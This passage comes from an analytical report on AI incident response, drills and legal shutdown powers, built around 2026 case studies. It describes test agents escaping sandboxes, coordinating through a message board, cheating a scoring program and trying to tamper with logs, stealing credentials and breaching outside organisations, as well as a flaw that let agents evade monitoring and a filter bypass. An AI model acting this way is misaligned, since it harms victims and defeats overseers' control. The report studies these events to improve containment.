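*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the safety framework of NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops models, mentions rolling back or discontinuing a model and, separately, conducting "regular safety drills". The quoted phrase describes a general practice rather than a particular drill with a date and a result. The paper gave NVIDIA 75 per cent for its escalation procedures, but the criterion is whether a framework describes clear procedures, so a company could score well without ever trying them.

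Other evidence is indirect. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers train staff on their response plans, including for problems that nobody has yet identified. In 2025, Somani and colleagues called for regular training exercises. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) published a ranking based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, in which developing incident response frameworks and playbooks for AI came third for cost-effectiveness. If specialists thought the field still had to develop these playbooks, it seems unlikely that they had been drilled extensively.

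Companies may hold drills that they never publish, and they also get practice from ordinary business. OpenAI, for example, has blocked users in Italy and taken an unreliable text classifier offline. These cases are some evidence that developers can restrict and withdraw products, but weaker evidence that they can do so at night, within an hour and with a cloud partner involved.

Perez's study of reported AI incidents gives another reason not to assume that the technical means exist. Among incidents with highly autonomous systems, he found 35 in which a stop was possible but absent. Thirty lacked the technology to stop the system, and the other five lacked the legal or institutional authority. However, only six of the 30 involved software agents. Most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, which have to detect a hazard on the road or in a shopping centre before they can stop. Perez also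 cautions that his judgements of how autonomous the systems were are among the least reliable in the study.

### What a drill should measure

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, to measure how long it takes to sort alerts, how fully the defenders implement their countermeasures, how long the intruder remains, and the quality of the defenders' disclosures. These measures are useful, but a developer also needs to know which delay does the most harm. An average response time won't show this, because the harm from a delay depends on how much harmful use continues during it.

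In this example, which uses invented figures, criminals misuse a model in 200 sessions an hour, 10 per cent of them through a cloud partner. The developer needs 6 hours to detect the problem, 4 to verify it and 3 to decide to withdraw the model. Misuse through the developer's own service then falls steadily to zero over 2 hours. Misuse through the partner continues at the same rate for 24 hours after the decision, then stops.

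| Step | Duration | Harmful sessions | Sessions saved by halving the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 hours | 1,200 | 600 |
| Verification | 4 hours | 800 | 400 |
| Decision | 3 hours | 600 | 300 |
| Withdrawal from the developer's own service | 2 hours | 180 | 90 |
| Withdrawal by the partner | 24 hours, from the decision | 480 | 240 |
| Total | 37 hours | 3,260 | |

After the decision, the developer's own service accounts for 180 sessions, as its rate falls evenly from 180 an hour to zero over two hours. The partner accounts for another 480, at 20 an hour for 24 hours. About 80 per cent of the harm occurs before anyone begins to withdraw the model.

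A drill that starts when the chief executive gives the order would therefore measure the step with the least room for improvement. A drill that starts with an alert would still miss the six hours of detection. Organisers could include those hours by simulating the misuse without warning staff, then recording when staff noticed it, when they concluded the problem was real, when someone made the decision and when the model stopped responding on each route.

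Suppose, with the same figures, that a circuit-breaker automatically halves harmful use of the developer's own service from the moment of detection, while people verify the problem and decide what to do. It would prevent 720 harmful sessions, even though it wouldn't affect use through the partner. Halving the detection time would prevent fewer. The circuit-breaker would also inconvenience lawful users for several hours, so the drill should count their lost sessions and measure how long essential customers take to start their fallbacks.

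The order of priorities depends on the assumptions. If the partner served half of the harmful sessions instead of a tenth, its delay after the decision would account for 2,400 of them, and halving that delay would prevent twice as many as halving the detection time. Each developer has to use its own figures, which it can get from drills or from delays measured in real incidents.

### What a faultless record proves

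Suppose a developer drills a withdrawal every three months and all four drills in a year succeed. If the procedure fails with probability *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of four successes is (1 − *p*)⁴, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 53 per cent. Four successful drills therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the procedure fails about half the time.

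If *n* drills all succeed, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A developer would need 59 drills without a failure to show that the rate is below 5 per cent, which would take almost 15 years at four drills a year. If one drill failed, the developer would need 93 drills in total.

The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble one another and the real emergency. Over 15 years, the developer would replace the model, the machines and most of the staff many times, so the early drills would have tested a different system. Drills announced in advance and held at quiet times are even weaker evidence.

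*Who Can Say No?* (2026) endorses the view of an international scientific panel on AI that stopping one incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. A successful drill with today's model likewise gives no assurance that a more capable successor could be contained.

Some parts of the response are easy enough to repeat often. Software could restore the fallback version on a replica every night and reach 59 attempts in two months. If the replica matched the live service, this would be decent evidence about the software, but it wouldn't show whether an executive would approve the rollback. Executives can't rehearse a withdrawal every night, and after ten rehearsals their approval would be little more than routine.

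Even a few drills can reveal common faults, and a fault has to appear only once for the developer to know that something needs repair. A fault that stops half of all attempts has a 94 per cent chance of appearing at least once in four drills. One that stops a tenth of them has only a 34 per cent chance, so organisers have to look for rarer faults deliberately, for example by making the usual engineer unavailable or directing the first call to the partner's night staff.

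## Real incidents as unplanned tests

Developers have published almost no drill results, but several have had to stop a model or a group of agents in real incidents. The delays in these incidents were unscripted, and decision-makers had to answer to real customers and investors. The public was using the model in the first three cases, while the developer was testing it or using it internally in the rest.

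### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's filters. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

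At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it announced the same day that it was cutting off every user of both models. The cut-off also covered partner platforms such as Amazon's, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

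On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some new models, quick notice of serious ways around its filters, and staff and computing power for joint research.

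The case shows that a developer can withdraw a model from all its users at short notice when a government orders it to. But customers had only three days to build products on Fable 5 before it was withdrawn, so the case, like those of Tay and Galactica, is a poor guide to how fast a company could withdraw a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

Anthropic and the government spent much of the 18 days reviewing the Amazon report and the evidence for it. An exercise that ends when the model goes offline would leave out this review, which took far longer than the withdrawal.

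They also had no agreed scale for judging how serious the flaw was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each method of bypassing filters on how much the method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could find the method. The first criterion would have mattered most on 12 June. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the withdrawal denied attackers very little, much like withdrawing FlowGPT after its open-weight competitor had appeared. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and its tests cover only the technique in the report.

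### A rollback and a silenced bot

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update reached users by 25 April. Users complained over the weekend, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on 27 April. That night, engineers tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. They began the rollback on 28 April and carried it out over about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults.

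The rollback took about a day on a model with a very large number of users, which suggests that a thirty-minute target, like the one imagined earlier for a drill, could be hard to meet on a service of that size. Changing the system prompt was faster, and engineers could do it while they prepared the rollback.

OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and user trials looked good. A drill that starts with an alert would not test whether managers listen to such doubts.

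On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and stopped the bot from replying in text. On 12 July, it said the cause was an update, active for 16 hours, to the software around the model. Replacing the model with an older version would therefore have left the fault in place. Engineers who practise only model rollbacks could lose time on the wrong remedy in such a case.

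### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, but most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents were supposed to fetch software packages through an internal server called Artifactory.

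According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on Artifactory in May. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

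The staff had detected the activity and worked out what was causing it, so a better alarm would not have helped much. They may have considered the alert correct but the activity harmless, since hacking is expected during a hacking test. A written rule could have required them to stop any test whose agents had started using a system outside the test, whatever the test was meant to measure.

The agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after opening the incident, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory again.

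The responders had closed particular routes but left the agents with the same kind of task and the same reason to look for another. If this had been a drill that ended when the new server came online, OpenAI would still have counted it as a success. The leaders responsible for incident response also did not grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

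### Two companies investigating one attack

| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent's file makes a production server reveal its configuration and credentials | Agents continue their test |
| 13 July | Staff cut off the agents' access | No response yet |
| 16 July | The company discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement | No response yet |
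| 17 July | Receives a query from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Does not yet know who the attacker is | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Does not yet know who the attacker is | Staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | Confirms that credentials found by OpenAI match stolen ones | Tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
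| 21 July | Learns the attacker's identity is now public | Discloses its role |

OpenAI first called Hugging Face as a worried customer, three days before it realised that its own agents were the likely attackers. The companies could establish the link only by combining their records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had seen both the account and the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

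But Hugging Face didn't need to know who was responsible before it acted. A week before the link to OpenAI emerged, it cut off the agents by closing the flaws they had used, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. This supports the idea behind RAND's "no-regret" responses, at least for a company defending its own systems. A minister deciding whether to retaliate would have had to wait until the link emerged.

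The attack spread over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught it, and that the company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests weekend alerts had been slower, which is the kind of fault an unannounced drill could have found.

Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the attack, but the models' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis within hours. A developer that tightens its filters during an emergency may therefore obstruct the victims' investigators unless it can approve them quickly.

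Investigators needed access to OpenAI to find out why the agents had attacked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members, who were joined by a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on site, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and their attempts included trying to tamper with logs. Responders who rely on logs to check whether a model has stopped would therefore want copies that the model cannot alter.

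### Stopping every copy

OpenAI took its first steps to stop the test five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In the meantime, at 14:43, the agents stole access tokens and began reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines that Artifactory ran on.

If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule had applied to this alert, it would have called for a pause at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the responders might not have been able to pause everything that quickly, because OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt tests company-wide when it published its report in August.

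On 20 July, staff disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and secured the weights. On 29 July, they found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down too. Although OpenAI controlled the machines and had a strong reason to search them, it took ten days after the alert to find the last known copy.

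Earlier agents had also left a signing key and forging code on Artifactory. Agents from a different internal model found them and regained administrator access on 19 July. Gruetzemacher had warned about dormant copies of an AI system, but here notes and stolen keys were enough for a different model to continue the work, even if no copy of the earlier one survived. A drill could test for this by planting a harmless key on a replica before the shutdown and checking whether the responders find it before they restore service.

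### Victims who learned late

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems itself, but other victims depended on a developer to tell them. An OpenAI agent opened Australian Medicare files on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to the national health data portal, as Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* (2026) reports.

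The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it took to tell the government. The first delay is a reason for better monitoring, and the second is a reason for a rule about whom to tell and how soon. An outsider can't separate the two without knowing when OpenAI noticed the access.

The Australian case was one of many. OpenAI has been searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by early October, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The company's public list had 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, when Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) appeared. In one, on 26 June, an agent under test found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and made a purchase with it, which OpenAI discovered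 in September. In another, a model broke into an organisation's internal system, changed it and kept its access after the changes were undone. Reversing an agent's visible changes therefore doesn't prove that the agent no longer has access.

Some victims searched for evidence themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its systems and found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits, which readers never saw, and had tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the agents had also sent millions of automated queries, which may have contributed to an outage in May. Without the publicity about Hugging Face, the foundation might have gone on treating the activity as ordinary bot traffic.

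OpenAI's agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and copied them to outside image-hosting sites. Sözcü reports that OpenAI could not match the images to accounts because it had removed identifying information before using them for training. Removing that information normally protects users' privacy, but here it also prevented OpenAI from warning the affected users directly.

Breaches by other developers' models became public one company at a time. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models' security. Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed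 the breached company's internal systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). Google and Anthropic also traced breaches to misconfigured test environments.

A contractor that tests models for several developers can make the same mistake for each of them, so when one client finds a breach, the others have reason to check their own tests. The contractor could warn them all the same day, whereas a developer that waits for a competitor's public disclosure may leave its own agents connected for weeks.

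### The delays compared

The table counts time from the model's release for Fable 5, and from the first breach of the company's production systems for the attack on Hugging Face. A dash marks a step without a firm date.

| Case | Use of the model | Start to detection | Detection to containment | Start to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Public | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Grok on X | Public | Hours | Hours, and 16 hours in all | Posts were public |
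| Claude Fable 5 | Public | 3 days at most | Same day as the order | 3 days |
| Hugging Face attack, victim's response | Under test | About 2 days, including containment | — | 5 days, to the public |
| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's response | Under test | 8 days | 5.5 hours to the first stop, 10 days to the last known copy | 9 days, to the victim |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Under test | More than 2 months | — | — |
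| Australian Medicare files | Internal | — | — | 84 days |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Under test | — | — | About 3 months or more, to the public |

People noticed problems with the public models within hours or days, while some problems with internal models lasted for weeks or months. This is partly because a public model has many users who can complain, but the faults also differ in how visible they are. Anyone could see Grok's posts, whereas an agent that quietly downloads files may leave nothing for an ordinary user to notice. Criminals who used a public model to plan break-ins would have good reason to hide it, so their misuse could go undetected for as long as the purchase from the wallet did.

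In the Hugging Face case, as in the worked example for drills, OpenAI took far longer to detect the incident than to take the first containment step. OpenAI's eight days would be longer if counted from the warnings in May and June.

The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it includes only incidents that somebody has found. The incidents that take longest to detect are the most likely to be missing. For example, the table would omit a break-in by an agent in June 2026 that nobody notices until 2027. Similarly, the incidents on OpenAI's list are concentrated in May and June, which may be when its agents misbehaved most or only the months its reviewers have examined most closely.

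Most of the dates also come from the companies whose conduct is in question. OpenAI admits several mistakes in its report, which makes the report more credible, but the company chose which events to include. METR's investigators could check some of OpenAI's account, but they were studying the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the period they examined. According to The Decoder, METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. Companies have most reason to be vague about when staff first saw each warning, and these researchers could establish those dates.

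### Pausing the work

After the attack, OpenAI also paused a type of training that prepares models for release. It announced on 18 August 2026 that it had suspended this training for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a research model got past a filter and reached outside services from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

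During this pause, OpenAI moved training into environments without internet access and tested their barriers by having teams of its own agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes attempts to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed.

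This comes closer to an operational drill than anything else a developer has made public, since the agents attacked real defences. However, it tested whether the barriers would hold, and gives little evidence of how quickly staff would respond if they failed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and the 30-minute rule does not help with unmonitored actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

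In the Intelligence Rising games, no team delayed its most powerful system over an imminent safety concern. The pauses are some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of that result, since OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in two months while its competitors carried on. But it was under heavy public pressure by then, both pauses were short, and neither took a product away from customers. Players in the games faced a harder choice, because they expected to lose the final victory if they waited.

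### Gaps the exercises had predicted

RAND's participants expected trouble with attribution, and OpenAI's link to the attack on Hugging Face emerged only a week after Hugging Face had stopped it. They also feared a wrong accusation, but none followed because Hugging Face said openly that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and when OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The police would have had to decide how to treat an attack that no person had ordered.

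The European officials in the FlowGPT sessions struggled to decide whether they were in a crisis. OpenAI's on-call staff had the same difficulty on 27 June, when they had evidence of strange behaviour but no clear threshold for stopping it. The sessions also proved realistic in making officials depend on what a developer chose to tell them, since the Australian government waited 84 days.

Contact points worked better between companies that already had a relationship. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and got answers on the day it asked about the stolen credentials. Many of the other organisations had no relationship with OpenAI. A list of contacts at large technology companies, like the one CISA's exercise helped to build, would not have covered a wiki or a foreign health portal.

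One Robot Insurgency group had worried that the agents would compromise the responders' communications. This nearly happened on a small scale when the agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, which its staff might have used to coordinate their response. OpenAI's report does not describe the agents using the credentials to follow the investigation. Responders could prepare by agreeing on a second channel and practising the switch to it.

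None of these incidents required anyone to disconnect power stations or stop robots across a country, so they don't show whether a government could do so. The agents in the Hugging Face case spread through several companies' computers, but those companies could still cut the agents off.

The published exercises also missed some problems that turned out to matter. None of their scenarios included a developer searching its own records for more than a hundred victims, or a victim whose AI tools refused to analyse the evidence. An organiser could add the second problem to a tabletop exercise with a single inject in which the response team's model refuses to analyse the attack logs. The organiser could then ask the team which other model they have ready and who has checked that it works.

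## Who has the legal power to order containment

OpenAI, xAI and Hugging Face each decided for themselves what to switch off. The Claude Fable 5 case is the only one in which a government ordered a developer to cut people off from a model, and lawyers disagree about whether the government had the power to do so.

Exercises can easily hide a lack of legal power to order containment. When RAND's groups advised isolating data centres, no one was playing a data centre's lawyer, who might have asked which law allowed it. A group can therefore finish with a plan that works only if the company agrees. An organiser could check for this by adding one scripted message in which the developer's general counsel says she will comply once she is shown the statute that authorises the order.

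Legal studies can identify who has the power to order containment without convening a cabinet for an exercise, but they can't show how quickly a minister would sign an order or whether the company would obey it. They can also miss powers that legislators wrote for floods or wars, so it helps to check them against the statutes.

### Export law as an off switch

The US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often used them to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

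The legal dispute is mainly about whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Under the export rules, a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

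Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model by collecting enough of its answers. The Harvard essay counters by comparing the model to ordinary software. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules expressly exclude that version from this kind of export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a narrower argument that some individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block such answers, a point on which the company and the government disagreed. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the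 existing controls had not traditionally covered it.

Rozenshtein called the government's legal theory plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which draws on the letter, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's view is more convincing, because the letter cites a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applies to foreign nationals from everywhere and doesn't identify the military use. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may never decide whether the order was legal.

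Anthropic obeyed the legally doubtful order within hours. An exercise can therefore realistically have a company comply with such an order, though another company might first ask a judge to suspend it.

Officials can also get a company to restrict a model without ordering it to. Gold's (2026) *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* and Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* both report that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the White House asked it to. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the administration had also asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and turned to export law only when the company refused. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. An exercise could include a request that the company refuses, so that officials have to decide what to do next.

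Export law is still a poor tool for containment. The order covered only foreign nationals, so American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that controls on the weights could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Customers also have to respond when a model is withdrawn. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to look for internal tools that still send requests to the model, including through another company's platform. It also warns that switching models may require them to recheck contracts and data-handling rules. A customer could rehearse these steps by simulating the sudden loss of its main model late on a Friday afternoon.

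### Older emergency powers

Sanctions law is another possible basis for a containment order. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners, and existing sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services. But the Harvard essay argues that the act is an even weaker basis for an order like the one to Anthropic, partly because it exempts "informational materials". Like export law, the act depends on a foreign connection, which may be absent if a gang in Ohio attacks a hospital in Ohio.

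The Communications Act goes further, but only after the president proclaims "a state or threat of war". The president may then close any "facility or station for wire communication", though it's debatable whether that includes a data centre full of AI chips. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, participants argued over who was behind the attack, and the answer would affect which powers the president had. If China has attacked, the president can point to a threat of war, but that's harder if the attackers are agents that no state controls.

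The Defense Production Act fits containment less well, since its best-known power is to make companies put government contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the government collect information from industry. The Biden administration used that power in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report their safety tests, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

CISA, the agency that ran the exercises with AI companies, can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies. It could order them to stop using a model, but it can't order a private developer to stop serving one.

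*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how the federal government could detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escaping control, the theft of a model's weights, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It recommended response plans with agreed triggers, regular drills, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. Because the study did not test officials in an exercise, it is better evidence that arrangements were missing than of how officials would cope without them.

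The last of those recommendations still looks necessary, because a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in June 2026 could reasonably have called any of four government bodies. That month, Commerce gave Anthropic its order, while the White House made the request to OpenAI. CISA had written the incident playbook, and NIST was leading work to add AI to existing response plans.

Two later steps changed who is responsible more than what officials can order. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence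 Force", as Gizmodo reported. A single official whom companies know to call could save time. But the title alone doesn't let Clayton stop a model, so he would have to persuade the company or an official with a statutory power to act.

### Bills for a shutdown order

Congress has several proposals to fill the gap. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to maintain the technical ability to stop new requests, block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular capabilities and shut the model down. They might also have to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. These requirements cover most of the measures in a containment playbook.

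The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by disabling one capability. The company would carry out the order, save the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had finished. Officials could then check compliance using audits, operational data or site visits. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, these rules would give officials and the company a procedure to rehearse.

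The bill's triggers mostly concern loss of control, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or getting unauthorised access to its own weights. In Anadolu's paraphrase, the government could also act if "unintended AI conduct" killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of damage. It's unclear whether this would cover the hospital break-ins, because the model does what the criminals ask. The flaw in Fable 5 had not caused such harm, so the bill would probably not have authorised the one order the government has given.

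The bill would also cover a company only if the model had cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, had outside users and brought in at least $500 million a year. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, so it apparently would not be covered. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, although news reports presented the bill as a response to it.

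Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware. That is almost fifteen times the daily revenue of a model that earns $500 million a year, but a fifth of the daily revenue of one that earns $36.5 billion. The second model's company could afford to disobey for a few days while it challenged the order, which might be when containment mattered most.

The Frontier Act, another House bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the government could also license independent organisations to assess how companies respond to the risks they detect. Officials could act before anyone died, but they would have to decide whether a risk was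 imminent, probably using the company's own evidence.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could give the federal government power to contain models while removing state requirements to report incidents.

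Senator John Kennedy proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. It would therefore do little about a company that doesn't want to use its switch. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's request to pass the bill quickly. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A revenue or computing threshold like the House bill's would address much of that objection.

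### Europe's power and its timetable

The European Union already has an express power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

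The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could produce a better restriction than an order drafted overnight, because the provider's engineers can explain which measures would work.

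It could also take weeks, because the act borrows a procedural rule from EU product law that gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. In the earlier example of a model with 200 harmful sessions an hour, 67,200 would occur in two calendar weeks. The rule has an exception for urgent cases, so officials could move faster if they were prepared to defend their reasons. A tabletop exercise could test how much evidence the Commission's lawyers would want before relying on the exception.

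Article 93 works best for a model that a company sells and controls, since a "recall" can't retrieve downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably couldn't have used Article 93 to stop tests of the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so a developer that overlooks the evidence for two months can still report on time.

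### Britain's gap and its emergency law

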